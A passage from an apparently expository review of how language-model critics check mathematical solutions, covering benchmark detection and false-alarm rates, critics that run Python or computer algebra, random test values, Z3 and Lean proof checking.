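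| Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.7% | 2.5% | 70.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.1% | 1.8% | 56.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 22.1% | 10.5% | 55.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 10.1% | 1.6% | 54.3% |

The weak critics failed mainly because they marked nearly every step as correct. GPT-4.1 has a lower false alarm rate than GPT-5, but only because it rarely flags anything.

The detection rates can count one mistake several times, because annotators marked a step wrong if it relied on an earlier error, even if the new reasoning was sound. A critic that noticed one bad line could therefore get credit for catching five wrong steps. On the stricter task of naming the first wrong step, GPT-5 succeeded in 62.7% of flawed solutions and accepted 78.6% of correct ones. Its combined score rose from 69.7 to 75.7 when the researchers had it judge every step and took the first one it rejected. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained even more from this,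 but several weaker critics got worse.

More reasoning also helped. The open model gpt-oss-120B's step-level F1 (calculated as in ProcessBench) rose from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. For the smaller gpt-oss-20B, a majority vote over up to 16 quick judgements made almost no difference.

Hard2Verify doesn't report calculation errors separately. Its annotators were told to check every computation and could use Python and Mathematica, so the 780 wrong steps should include wrong calculations. But Pandit and colleagues' examples of errors a critic missed are an unjustified generalisation and an incomplete case analysis. GPT-4.1 caught 14.1% of the wrong steps, but that doesn't mean it misses six out of seven wrong multiplications.

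*Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on expert-graded, olympiad-level proofs. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four smaller open models judged whole proofs as correct or incorrect. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at its low reasoning setting. The smaller models rejected correct proofs about as often as the larger ones did, but accepted flawed proofs more often.

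Naik and colleagues describe two ways critics let errors through. Some repeated the proof's faulty reasoning and approved it, much as Qwen3-8B did with the bandages. Others supplied a missing argument themselves and treated the proof as complete. The researchers used another AI model to search for prompts that would prevent this, and found 12 that together led gpt-oss-120B to identify nearly all of 140 known errors. No single prompt caught nearly as many, and the strictest caught 108.

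They then built a second set of prompts to balance detection against false alarms. In the final version, the critic judges each proof 12 times and accepts it if at least eight verdicts are favourable. This brought some of the smaller models close to the larger ones. But in one of the prompts, they tell the critic to be lenient about computational details in geometry if the main argument is correct. That may be sensible for grading a proof, but someone who wants the numbers checked needs a critic that is strict about those details.

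This study doesn't separate errors by type either, and none of these studies gives a detection rate for calculation errors alone on a current model. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the closest figures for calculation errors alone are for GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. Critics have clearly improved a great deal since then, but their scores on olympiad proofs can't show how much better they have become at catching a misplaced digit or a flipped sign.

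### Why false alarms matter

A critic's detection rate can change greatly without any change in its ability. In tests by Li and colleagues, LLaMA-2-13B reported an error in 84% of the flawed grade-school solutions when it also had to name the type of error, but in only 3% of the same solutions when it also had to name the step where the error occurred. Every solution in the main test was flawed, so the test couldn't penalise false alarms.

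False alarms also build up over a long solution, just as slips do. If a critic wrongly flags a fraction *f* of correct steps, each independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* correct steps is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If a critic wrongly flags 2% of correct steps, it has a 32% chance of flagging at least one step in a solution with 19 correct steps, and a 98% chance in a solution with 200. Tyen and colleagues suggest that their critics did poorly on correct solutions for a similar reason, because each additional check gives a critic another chance to report a mistake.

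The independence assumption is probably too pessimistic for real critics, because their false alarms seem to come in clusters. GPT-5 wrongly flagged 5.7% of correct steps in Hard2Verify, where solutions average about nine steps. If its false alarms were independent, it would reject about 41% of correct nine-step solutions, but it rejected only 6 of the 42 correct solutions, or 14%. Many of its false alarms must have fallen in solutions that did contain an error, perhaps because it flagged a correct step near the wrong one. However, the sample is small, and the correct solutions may have been shorter than average.

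How much a person can trust a critic's flag also depends on how rare errors are. Suppose a critic catches 70% of wrong calculations and wrongly flags 2% of correct ones. If 1 calculation in 20 is wrong, about 65% of the critic's flags are right. If only 1 in 1,000 is wrong, 100,000 calculations contain 100 errors. The critic catches 70 of them but raises almost 2,000 false alarms, so only about 3% of its flags are right. For most flags to be right at that error rate, the false alarm rate would have to be below about 0.07%. As solvers become more accurate, a critic with the same detection and false alarm rates becomes less useful.

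Critics can wrongly flag many errors even in a set full of flawed solutions. GPT-4 Turbo had the best F1 in DeltaBench, with an average recall of 57% and an average precision of 37%. Stricter instructions can lead critics to reject more correct work. When Naik and colleagues told critics to check each step strictly, the critics accepted very few flawed proofs but rejected many more correct ones than before. The balanced accuracy of GPT-5.2, at its high reasoning setting, fell by 27.3 percentage points.

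False alarms about calculations can be quick to dismiss. If a critic claims that 17 × 24 is 398 and not 408, anyone with a calculator can reject the claim in seconds. If the critic says only that the step "appears incorrect", the person must first work out what the critic objected to. A false alarm about a gap in an olympiad proof may take an expert an hour to rule out.

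## Critics that run code to check a number

A critic that recomputes 17 × 24 in words can make a mistake as easily as the solver did. A tool-using critic does the multiplication with code, usually a short Python program that it writes. The computer does the arithmetic reliably, but the language model still chooses which claim to check, writes the program and interprets the output, and it can make a mistake at any of these steps.

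### Two checks, step by step

In the pencil problem, the critic picks out the claim that 17 × 24 = 398 and writes a program like this:

```python
claimed = 398
result = 17 * 24
print(result, result == claimed)
```

Python prints `408 False`. The critic reads the output and reports that the product should be 408.

The same method works for claims that few people could check in their heads. Suppose £2,500 earns 3.6% interest a year, added monthly, for five years. A solution gives the monthly rate as 0.036 ÷ 12 = 0.003, the growth factor as 1.003⁶⁰ ≈ 1.187 and the final balance as 2,500 × 1.187 = £2,967.50. The critic checks each line separately:

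```python
print(round(0.036 / 12, 6))     # solution: 0.003
print(round(1.003 ** 60, 3))    # solution: 1.187
print(round(2500 * 1.187, 2))   # solution: 2967.50
```

The program prints 0.003, 1.197 and 2967.5, so the growth factor is wrong. The program multiplies by the solver's own factor, so the last line passes and the critic can identify the second line as the first error. A program that calculated the balance from scratch would print 2992.24, which would show that the solver made an error but not which line it was on.

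Both programs take their formulas from the solution, so neither would catch an error in how the problem was set up. They also work only for claims about particular numbers, and a step like expanding (2x − 3)² needs a symbolic check.

### Early systems

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) had language models check their own answers with tools and then correct them. For mathematics, ChatGPT wrote a program to solve each word problem. A Python interpreter ran the program and returned either an error message or the value of the answer. ChatGPT then criticised the program and rewrote it, up to four times.

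On GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school math problems, having the model criticise its program using the interpreter's output raised accuracy from 72.5% to 78.2%. Accuracy rose to 77.0% when the model didn't see the output, so the output added only 1.2 points. It mattered more for the older model text-davinci-003, whose accuracy fell from 70.1% to 68.3% without the output and rose to 72.2% with it.

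One reason for the small effect is that the interpreter ran the program under review rather than a separate check. The interpreter does a program's arithmetic correctly, so running the program can reveal a crash or an absurd result but seldom a calculation error. Code can find more calculation errors in a solution written in words.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter*, moved closer to a separate check. They used a version of GPT-4 that could run Python as it worked, and told it to verify its answer with more code. The model marked its answer True, False or Uncertain, and tried the problem again if it marked the answer False.

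On MATH, a set of competition-style problems, the model scored 69.7% without the extra check, 69.3% when it checked in words and 73.5% when it checked with code. Checking in words lowered the score in four of seven subjects, while checking with code raised it in all seven. The gain from code was largest in number theory (77.2% to 85.6%) and smallest in prealgebra (86.3% to 86.5%), which was already the strongest subject. Geometry also gained little (53.4% to 54.0%), though it had far more room to improve. The researchers suggest that geometry problems often need images as well as text.

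The verdicts were also useful for choosing between several attempts. Each attempt votes for its answer, and a vote counts for more if the check succeeded:

score(*a*) = *w*_T × *n*_T(*a*) + *w*_U × *n*_U(*a*) + *w*_F × *n*_F(*a*)

Here *n*_T(*a*) is the number of attempts that gave answer *a* and marked it True, *w*_T is the weight of each such vote, and the other terms are defined the same way for Uncertain and False. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.2, for example, two attempts that answer 408 and pass their checks outvote three that answer 398 and fail theirs, by 2 to 0.6. With 16 attempts per problem, accuracy reached 84.3%. Much of that increase probably came from having 16 attempts, but the weighted vote beat an ordinary majority vote. About 96% of the answers the model marked True were right.

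### Small models with a calculator

By 2025, researchers were using code to make up for weak arithmetic in much smaller critics. In *T1*, Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) asked Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters to check sums of several three-digit numbers. The larger model's accuracy held steady as the sums got longer, but the smaller model's fell sharply. Letting the smaller model write and run code removed most of the drop.

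Their system, T1, uses code as a filter. A small model generates 64 solutions to a problem. For each, it writes a program that follows the solution's reasoning, runs it and uses the output to decide whether the solution's answer is right. A second verifier, either a PRM or a model that reasons in words, scores the solution as usual. The final score is the product

score = *f* × *r*

where *f* is 1 if the solution passes the code check and 0 if it fails, and *r* is the second verifier's score. T1 then adds up the scores of solutions that share an answer and returns the answer with the highest total.

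On 500 MATH problems, Llama-3.2-1B with T1 did better than Llama-3.1-8B answering each problem once. In a fairer comparison of the verifiers, a 1-billion-parameter verifier with the code filter also beat an 8-billion-parameter one without it. The filter's programs took about 611 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per solution, compared with 4,431 for the written verification.

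The filter helped most in algebra, number theory and counting, but scores fell in geometry and on the hardest level of problems. When a faulty program rejects a correct solution, *f* is 0, and the solution stays rejected whatever score the second verifier gives it.

Kang and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that tools help. To check equations *a* + *b* = *c*, where *a* and *b* are below some number *M*, they argue that a model without a tool must memorise an amount of information that grows with *M*³, while a model that can call an adding tool doesn't need to memorise any of it. But this treats addition as a table of facts, and a model that has learned to add column by column doesn't need the table. The argument may help explain why a tiny model struggles, but it doesn't prove that a critic needs tools.

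### GenPRM

The systems so far check whole answers. GenPRM, which Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GenPRM*, describe, checks every step. It is a process reward model, but it reasons before it gives a score. For each step it writes an analysis in words and then a Python program. The system runs the program and adds the output to the text, and the model then answers whether the step is correct. Its score for step *t* is the probability it gives to the word "Yes":

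*r*ₜ = P(Yes | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *v*₁, …, *v*ₜ, *f*₁, …, *f*ₜ)

In this formula, *s*ₜ is the problem together with all earlier steps, *a*ₜ is the step under review, each *v* is the analysis and code that GenPRM wrote for a step, and each *f* is what that code printed. The model writes *vₜ*, receives *fₜ*, and then gives its verdict, so the result of the calculation is already in the text when it judges the step. The small models that compared 16 with 16 had no such result in their text.

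GenPRM can also judge each step several times, writing a new analysis and program each time. It averages the scores and accepts the step if the average is at least 0.5.

To make the training data, Zhao and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B write many solutions to each of 7,500 MATH problems. To estimate how much each step helped, they had a second model complete the solution 32 to 128 times from just before the step, and again from just after it. They divided the share of completions that reached the right answer after the step by the share that did before it, and labelled the step correct if this ratio was at least 0.8. If the share fell from 60% to 30%, for example, the ratio was 0.5.

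The ratio has an advantage over the simpler rule of accepting any step from which some completion succeeds, because models sometimes recover from a wrong step and still reach the right answer. On ProcessBench, with a single judgement per step, the ratio gave an average F1 of 75.2, against 73.2 for the simpler rule.

QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, then wrote an analysis and a program for each step, received the program's output and gave its own verdict. The researchers kept a solution only if QwQ's verdicts matched the labels on every step. This removed about half the data and left 23,000 examples, which they used to train models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters.

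With eight judgements per step, the 7-billion-parameter GenPRM reached an average F1 of 80.5 on ProcessBench. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a conventional PRM ten times its size, scored 78.3. A version of GenPRM trained on the same examples to immediately answer "Yes" or "No" scored 60.0. But on the grade-school problems, GenPRM scored 81.0, while a conventional PRM of the same size scored 82.4.

### How much running the code adds

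Zhao and colleagues also trained versions of the 7-billion-parameter model on only the analyses or only the code, and switched off parts of the full model. These are the average F1 scores on ProcessBench with eight judgements per step:

| Training examples | What the critic wrote | Code run? | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | Code | No | 64.2 |
| Code only | Code | Yes | 69.6 |
| Analysis only | Analysis | – | 78.8 |
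| Analysis and code | Code | No | 61.5 |
| Analysis and code | Code | Yes | 66.5 |
| Analysis and code | Analysis | – | 79.3 |
| Analysis and code | Analysis and code | No | 79.9 |
| Analysis and code | Analysis and code | Yes | 80.5 |

Running the code adds about 5 points when the critic writes only code. When the fully trained model also writes an analysis, running the code adds only 0.6 points, which could be chance, since no margins of error are reported. Analysis alone scores 78.8 and everything together scores 80.5, but those scores come from two differently trained models, so the 1.7-point difference may come partly from the training.

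The written analysis already includes many of the calculations. In one example, a solution had to find the distance between the two foci of the ellipse x² + 4y² = 9, which requires √(9 − 9/4). The solution turned this into √(27/4 − 9/4), subtracting 9/4 twice. GenPRM worked out in words that 9 is 36/4, so the difference is 27/4, and rejected the step without running any code, which could only have confirmed the verdict.

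Code also can't help much with errors that aren't about calculation. Suppose calculation errors make up 20% of the errors in a test and the analysis already locates 85% of them. Even if running code located the other 15%, *w*, the share of wrong solutions in which the critic locates the error, would rise by only 3 percentage points. That would raise F1 from about 82 to 84 for a critic with a *w* of 75% and a *c* of 90%.

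ProcessBench probably doesn't contain enough heavy calculation to show a larger gain. The results for its four parts suggest this, though it is hard to confirm without labels for error type. In the full model, running the code added nothing on the grade-school problems, 0.6 points on MATH and between 0.3 and 1.3 points on the two olympiad-level sets. Grade-school solutions are mostly arithmetic, but their numbers are usually small enough for a model of this size to handle in words. Competition problems tend to use numbers that a person can work with by hand.

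T1's test with three-digit sums was the opposite case, because it contained only arithmetic and the critic was too weak to do it in words. These results suggest that running code helps when a solution contains calculations that the critic can't do reliably itself. A better test for today's critics would use long decimals, large products or hundreds of small calculations, and compare the same critic with and without code execution.

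Running code to check a number can take so little time that even a small gain justifies it. In one log, a Python program that compared two square-root expressions finished in about 0.03 seconds.

### Units and numerical answers in science

That log comes from *CoSineVerifier* (Feng, An and colleagues, 2025), which presents a tool-using verifier for scientific questions. The verifier has an easier task than the critics above, because it receives a reference answer and only has to decide whether the solution's final answer matches. It ignores errors in the steps. But it still has many of the same numerical difficulties, because two correct answers can look very different.

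In the example, a block slides down a moving wedge, and the solution gives the time as 8√(5 + 2.5√3)/5 seconds. The reference answer is √(1604(2 + √3)/505). The two expressions are hard to compare by eye. The verifier wrote a program that evaluated both, got 4.89 and 3.44, and rejected the solution.

Feng and colleagues collected 63,374 cases in which existing verifiers disagreed, and used language models to sort them by type of error. Inaccurate calculation was the most common type, at 25%, and errors of rounding or interval boundaries made up another 8%. They therefore let their new verifier, a model with 4 billion parameters, call Python or a unit converter.

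The researchers first trained the verifier on examples of tool use, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. A correct verdict earned 1 point, or 1.5 if the verifier had used a tool. A wrong verdict earned nothing if the verifier had used a tool and lost half a point if it hadn't. On questions where the verifier called a tool, reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 76.9% to 90.0%, so access to tools evidently wasn't enough without practice in using them.

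| Verifier | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard | SCI-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoSineVerifier, 4B, with tools | 96.6% | 91.9% | 89.7% |
| o3 | 96.1% | 88.7% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 96.0% | 84.6% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, before this training | 94.7% | 84.1% | 82.4% |

The verifier beats o3, a much larger reasoning model, by a modest but consistent margin. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tools, since the verifier was also trained for this exact task and the other models reasoned only in words.

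### When running the code takes minutes

Scientific tools can take far longer to run than a multiplication. In *Sci-PRM*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied solutions that use such tools, for example to search a protein database or calculate the properties of a molecule. Their model, Sci-PRM, reads each tool call and its recorded output and predicts whether the step is right, without running the code again.

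They trained it on about 17,800 solutions in biology, chemistry, physics and other sciences. They counted a step as wrong if its code crashed or ran for more than 300 seconds. For the remaining steps, they continued the solution several times and marked the step correct only if enough of the continuations reached the known answer.

Qwen3-VL-8B, the model that Sci-PRM is built on, correctly judged 51% of the steps with tool calls in a set of biology questions. When it could run the code, it correctly judged 86% (the paper's text gives 81%), but each check took about 283 seconds, mostly spent waiting for outside services. Sci-PRM correctly judged 76%, taking 0.76 seconds per check.

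Sci-PRM's 76% is barely above the 75% that a judge would have scored by rejecting every step, since only about a quarter of these steps were correct. Sci-PRM is still more useful than such a judge because it recognised more than half of the correct steps, but running code was clearly better.

The paper also reports much lower F1 scores for judges on steps with tool calls than on other steps. GPT-5-Mini's fell from 83% to 53%, and Sci-PRM's from 83% to 56%. Random guessing also fell, from 61% to 35%, because this F1 measures how well a judge finds correct steps, and correct steps were much rarer among the tool calls. Balanced accuracy, which corrects for this, shows only a small difference for Sci-PRM. It is about 70% on steps with tool calls and 73% on the others, calculated from the published precision and recall.

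A model that predicts what a program should do, without running it, is still checking by reading. That may be a sensible compromise for a database search that takes five minutes, but for the interest calculation, running the program is faster and more reliable.

### When the tool call fails

A crash in the critic's own program is not evidence about the solution, because the critic may have misspelled a variable or started a search that never finishes. The critic should repair the program or report that the step is unchecked, as GPT-4 could with its Uncertain verdict. In CRITIC and in Sci-PRM's training data, the code belonged to the solution under review, so a crash could be evidence about the solution. A critic can also get stuck calling tools over and over, as Feng and colleagues' verifier often did when they skipped the first stage of training.

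Rounding causes subtler trouble. Python stores most decimals approximately, so it evaluates `0.1 + 0.2 == 0.3` as False. A critic that tests decimals for exact equality will raise false alarms over differences in the seventeenth digit. It needs a tolerance *t*, and should accept a claim if

|claimed value − computed value| ≤ *t*

The right tolerance depends on the step. If the solver in the interest example had correctly rounded the growth factor to 1.197, the balance would have been £2,992.50, 26p more than the exact figure. Rounding to three decimals can change the factor by up to 0.0005, which changes the balance by up to £1.25 on £2,500, so a difference of 26p is acceptable. The wrong factor, 1.187, makes the balance £24.74 too low, which is too large an error to come from rounding.

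A single rule for comparing answers can be too loose or too strict, depending on the problem. Feng and colleagues instruct the verifier to treat answers as equal if they agree after rounding to two decimal places. This works for 32/11 and 2.909, but applied literally, it would also accept 0.004 when the answer is 0.001, because both round to 0.00. A 3% tolerance would accept 17 × 24 = 398, which is 2.5% too low, so a product of whole numbers should have to match exactly.

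A unit conversion can go wrong before the calculation begins. In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, the solution gave an energy of −7.00 kJ/mol, and the reference answer was 5.48 × 10²² eV per mole. The verifier dropped the minus sign when it entered the solution's value into its converter. The converter returned 4.37 × 10²², which didn't match the reference, so the verdict of "incorrect" was still right. If the reference had been 4.37 × 10²², the verifier might have accepted an answer with the wrong sign.

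The critic is also instructed to accept a correct number without units, such as 16 for 16 km. This is reasonable when the question fixes the unit, but it could hide an error such as confusing metres with kilometres. Angles often cause errors in code because Python's cosine function expects radians. The cosine of 86° is about 0.07, but `math.cos(86)` returns about −0.38, so a critic that doesn't convert degrees to radians will reject a correct value.

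A critic can ignore or misread a correct output, as Gemini did when it miscopied results in Bie and colleagues' tests. It may also explain away an unwelcome result. GenPRM came close to this in one check, where the solution had replaced cos 86° with sin 2° instead of sin 4° (90 − 86 = 4). GenPRM's written analysis approved the step, but its program then compared cos 86° with sin 2° and printed False.

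After the symbolic comparison failed, GenPRM's output first suggested that the values might still be equal numerically. A second comparison also printed False, and the output then raised floating-point precision as a possible cause. GenPRM concluded that the values were different only after writing them out as 0.0698 and 0.0349, and it then found the mistake in the angle. Running the code led it to correct a wrong judgement, but it could have stopped at either of the earlier explanations. Printing both decimals at the start would have made a precision error implausible, since one value is twice the other.

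## Checking algebra with computer algebra and test values

The step (2x − 3)² = 4x² − 12x − 9 is meant to hold for every value of x, so a critic has to compare two expressions rather than two numbers. It can use a computer algebra system, software that manipulates formulas exactly, or substitute numbers for x and see whether the two sides agree.

### Comparing two expressions

To check the step with computer algebra, the critic subtracts one side from the other and simplifies. This program uses SymPy, a free Python library:

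```python
from sympy import symbols, expand

x = symbols('x')
written = 4*x**2 - 12*x - 9
print(expand((2*x - 3)**2 - written))
```

It prints 18, where a correct step would give 0. The two sides differ by 18 for every x, so any test value also reveals the error. At x = 0 the sides are 9 and −9, and at x = 10 they are 289 and 271.

The most obvious check in SymPy, `==`, would make a critic reject correct expansions, because it tests whether two expressions have the same form. It returns False for (x + 1)² and x² + 2x + 1, as SymPy's *Gotchas and Pitfalls* warns. In MATLAB, `isequal` compares form and `isAlways` compares mathematical value, as MathWorks' *Check Symbolic Equations, Inequalities, and Conditional Statements* explains.

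Steps between equations need a different test. Going from 3x² − 12x − 33 = 0 to x² − 4x − 11 = 0 is valid, although the left-hand sides are different expressions. The critic has to check that one left-hand side is a non-zero multiple of the other. It can also substitute the solver's final answer into the original equation. At x = 2 + √15 the two sides are 61 + 4√15 and 43 + 4√15, which again differ by 18.

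For polynomials, the symbolic method always gives an answer in principle. The software multiplies everything out and collects like terms, and two polynomials are equal for all values exactly when their coefficients match. But the expansion can be enormous. The product (a₁ + b₁)(a₂ + b₂)…(a₅₀ + b₅₀) expands to 2⁵⁰ terms, more than a quadrillion, while evaluating it at chosen numbers takes 50 additions and 49 multiplications.

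### How many test values are enough

A clear difference at one test value proves that two expressions are not equivalent, but different expressions can also agree at some values. For example, the false identity x³ = x holds at −1, 0 and 1. A non-zero polynomial of degree *d* in one variable has at most *d* roots, so if two such polynomials of degree *d* or less agree at *d* + 1 different values, they are the same. Three values are therefore enough to compare two quadratics.

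This doesn't work with several variables, because a polynomial can then be zero at infinitely many points. For example, (x + y)² = x² + y² holds whenever x or y is 0. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma gives a guarantee for random values instead. Let *P* be the difference between the two sides, and suppose it isn't the zero polynomial. Let *d* be its total degree, which is the largest sum of exponents in any term. If a program picks the value of each variable independently and uniformly from a finite set *S* of numbers, then

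Pr(*P* = 0 at the chosen point) ≤ *d* / |*S*|

where |*S*| is the number of values in the set. For (x + y)² and x² + y², *P* is 2xy and *d* is 2. If the program picks from the whole numbers 0 to 999, the lemma puts the chance of missing the error at no more than 0.2%. The exact chance is 0.1999%, so the bound is very close here.

Repeated tests quickly reduce the risk. With *k* independent tests, the chance of missing a false identity is at most (*d* / |*S*|)ᵏ. For a difference of total degree 20 and a set of 1,000 values:

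| Random tests | Chance of missing a false identity, at most |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.04% |
| 3 | 8 in a million |
| 5 | 3.2 in a billion |

The bound does not depend on the number of variables. It holds only if the test values are random, so the program should draw them rather than let the critic choose easy ones like 0 and 1. The arithmetic must also be exact, which it is for Python's integers but not for its floating-point numbers.

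### When no general test exists

The lemma works because a non-zero polynomial can't be 0 at too many points of a large set, but other functions can. For example, sin(πx) is 0 at every whole number, and |x| − x is 0 at every positive number. A program that tested the first only at whole numbers, or the second only at positive numbers, would never find that the function is non-zero elsewhere.

Symbolic methods also have a limit. In 1968 the mathematician Daniel Richardson proved that no program can correctly decide, for every expression in a variable x, whether it is zero for all x. His proof covers expressions built from x, the rational numbers, π and ln 2 using addition, subtraction, multiplication, sines, exponentials and absolute values. Programs can still decide many individual cases, such as sin²x + cos²x − 1.

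Software handles the undecided cases in different ways. Mathematica's manual gives an example using log 4 + 2 log sin(π/8) and log(2 − √2), which are the same number. When each is inside the error function, a function used in statistics, Mathematica's ordinary equality test returns no verdict. `PossibleZeroQ` returns True for the difference, with a message that it couldn't establish this rigorously. *Development Tips*, a page on SymPy's wiki, recommends simplifying the difference first and trying `equals` if that fails. However, a True from `equals` could be wrong because random numerical tests don't prove equality, as SymPy developer Aaron Meurer points out in *Mathematical equality of objects or expression in SymPy*.

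In these cases the step remains unchecked, as it does when the critic's program crashes. If the difference between the two sides does not simplify to 0, the simplifier may have missed a way to reduce it, so the critic needs a value at which the two sides clearly differ before it can call the step wrong.

### Steps that are true only for some values

Suppose a problem asks for the number x that satisfies √(x²) = 2x + 3. A solver replaces √(x²) with x, gets x = 2x + 3, and answers −3. The two expressions are equal for every positive x, so tests at positive values don't reveal the error. A test at x = −1 does, because √(x²) is 1 and x is −1. The correct answer is also −1, which makes both sides of the original equation equal to 1.

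Computer algebra can produce the same mistake if the critic gives it a wrong assumption. By default, SymPy treats x as complex and does not simplify √(x²). If the critic declares x positive, perhaps to make expressions easier to simplify, SymPy reduces √(x²) − x to 0 and the critic accepts the wrong step. Substituting −3 into the original equation would reveal the error, because one side would be 3 and the other −3.

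Some software makes such simplifications on request. Calc, the calculator in the text editor Emacs, can apply simplifications that its manual calls "unsafe", such as turning √(x²) into x. Mathematica normally expands (ab)ᶜ to aᶜbᶜ only if c is a whole number, but Wolfram's *Algebraic Manipulation* describes a command, `PowerExpand`, that expands it anyway. If a and b are both −1 and c is ½, then (ab)ᶜ is 1 but aᶜbᶜ is −1.

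A critic that uses SymPy could also wrongly reject a correct step if it leaves out a condition stated in the problem. John D. Cook's *Simplifying expressions in SymPy* (2026) explains that SymPy doesn't combine √(x − 1)√(x + 1) into √(x² − 1) because at x = −2 the first expression is −√3 and the second is √3. SymPy does combine them if the user declares that x isn't negative, which a critic could do when the problem states that x is at least 1.

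Cancelling a common factor is risky when the factor can be zero. In an example from the SymPy tutorial, `simplify` turns (x³ + x² − x − 1)/(x² + 2x + 1) into x − 1, although the original fraction is 0/0 at x = −1. The MATLAB manual describes x + 1 = (x² + 2x + 1)/(x + 1) as true for all values of x, but the right-hand side is undefined at x = −1.

This matters most when a solver divides an equation by a factor that can be zero. For example, dividing both sides of x² + 2x + 1 = 5(x + 1) by x + 1 gives x + 1 = 5, so x = 4. A simplifier confirms both divisions, and 4 satisfies the original equation, but the solver has lost the other solution, x = −1. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, calls this a "completeness blind spot". Substituting an answer can show that it is a solution, but not that it is the only one.

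Logarithms can cause a similar error. A solver who rewrites log(x²) = log 9 as 2 log x = log 9 finds 3 but loses −3, because negative numbers have no real logarithm. In the complex numbers, −3 has infinitely many logarithms, which differ by multiples of 2πi, and software has to choose one. With the usual choice, 2 log(−3) is log 9 + 2πi, so the rewritten equation still fails at −3. Inverse trigonometric functions also return only one of many possible angles. The sine of 150° is ½, but the inverse sine of ½ is 30°, so replacing sin⁻¹(sin x) with x is valid only when x is between −90° and 90°.

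A careful critic would take its assumptions from the problem and test values from every part of the range they allow, including negative numbers, fractions and any point where a denominator is zero. It would also check whether the factor in each division could be zero. These checks would catch all of the examples above, but they depend on the critic identifying where a restriction might matter.

### Bugs in computer algebra systems

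Sometimes the software itself is wrong. In 2014 Durán, Pérez and Varona described in *The Misfortunes of a Trio of Mathematicians Using Computer Algebra Systems* how a bug in Mathematica had misled them. They were looking for counterexamples to their own conjecture by calculating determinants of integer matrices, so rounding couldn't affect the results. One of them found apparent counterexamples with Mathematica, but another checked them with Maple, a rival system, and found that they weren't counterexamples. Mathematica then produced "counterexamples" to a theorem proved in 1961, and gave different answers when it ran the same calculation twice.

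Durán and colleagues traced the problem to determinants with very large entries. For one 14 × 14 matrix, Mathematica returned about −3.26 × 10⁹⁷⁶⁸ and then −8.16 × 10⁹⁷⁶⁸. The true value is about 1.95 × 10⁹⁷⁶², so both answers had the wrong sign and were more than a million times too large. They reported the bug in October 2013. In version 10, released in June 2014, their original procedure no longer triggered the bug, but other matrices still did.

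Durán and colleagues recommend using at least two systems when nobody can easily check an answer without a computer. They found the bug this way, but two systems aren't always enough. In another of their examples, Mathematica and Maple both gave 0 for the double integral of |e^(2πix) + e^(2πiy)| for x and y from 0 to 1. The integral can't be 0 because the function is positive almost everywhere, and the correct value is 4/π, or about 1.27. Averaging the function at a few hundred random points would have exposed the error. They also suggest comparing a symbolic result with a numerical one, which is probably the better advice for a critic.

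Users also have little way of knowing when a system is reliable. *Mathematical Logic in Computer Science* (2018) describes a case in which two systems gave conflicting results. Researchers had no formal statement of the conditions under which the outputs were guaranteed, so they could resolve the conflict only by running both systems on many random inputs. Still, such a bug is very unlikely to affect the expansion of (2x − 3)². In ordinary algebra, a critic is much more likely to go wrong by giving the software a bad assumption or the wrong expression.

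### What constraint solvers add

Simplifying a difference can check an equation, but many steps are inequalities or hold only under conditions. A constraint solver such as Z3, from Microsoft Research, can handle many of these by searching for values that satisfy a list of conditions. To check a claim, the critic gives Z3 the known conditions and the negation of the claim. If no values satisfy them all, Z3 returns "unsat", which means the claim has no counterexample. Any values it finds are a counterexample, which a person can check by hand. Z3 can also return "unknown".

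To check the step √(x²) = x, the critic would call the root y and look for values with y ≥ 0, y² = x² and y ≠ x. One solution is x = −1, y = 1, so the step is wrong. If the problem also states that x ≥ 0, there are no solutions and the step is valid. When the conditions involve only polynomials and real numbers, an algorithm can always determine whether a solution exists, though it can take impractically long. No algorithm can do this for all polynomial equations in whole numbers.

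*Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (Zhou and Zhang, 2025) presents MATH-VF, a critic that uses both SymPy and Z3. A language model first translates the solution into a simple formal language and records which earlier statements each conclusion depends on. The critic then receives each conclusion with only the relevant statements, usually no more than four, and chooses which tools to call.

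Their worked example contains an instructive mistake. The critic has to check that if

*f* = 3ˣx² − 3ˣy − 3ˣ + x² − y − 1

is negative, then x² < y. As printed, the computer algebra tool factors *f* into (3ˣ + 1)(x² − y + 1). The first bracket is always positive, so the second must be negative, and Z3 correctly confirms that this would make x² less than y. The critic accepts the claim.

But the second bracket should be x² − y − 1, and the claim is false. At x = y = 0, *f* is −2, yet x² is not less than y. The wrong sign may be only a typing error in the paper. Z3 couldn't have caught it, because the critic gave Z3 the factored inequality and not *f*. Evaluating both expressions at x = y = 0 would have exposed the error, since the printed factorisation gives +2 there and *f* gives −2.

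### What proof checkers add

A proof checker such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every inference follows its rules. For algebra, the main benefit is that a solver can't silently skip a side condition. These two lines are in Lean:

```lean
example (x : ℝ) : (2*x - 3)^2 = 4*x^2 - 12*x + 9 := by ring
example (x : ℝ) (h : 0 ≤ x) : Real.sqrt (x^2) = x := Real.sqrt_sq h
```

In the first, the `ring` command proves polynomial identities. It fails if the 9 has a minus sign. In the second, *h* is the condition that x isn't negative, and Lean rejects the line without it. Using this rule to solve √(x²) = 2x + 3 would require proving that x ≥ 0, which is impossible because the solution is −1. Likewise, the rule for cancelling a factor from both sides of an equation requires a proof that the factor isn't zero, so the solver who divided by x + 1 would have to deal with x = −1 separately.

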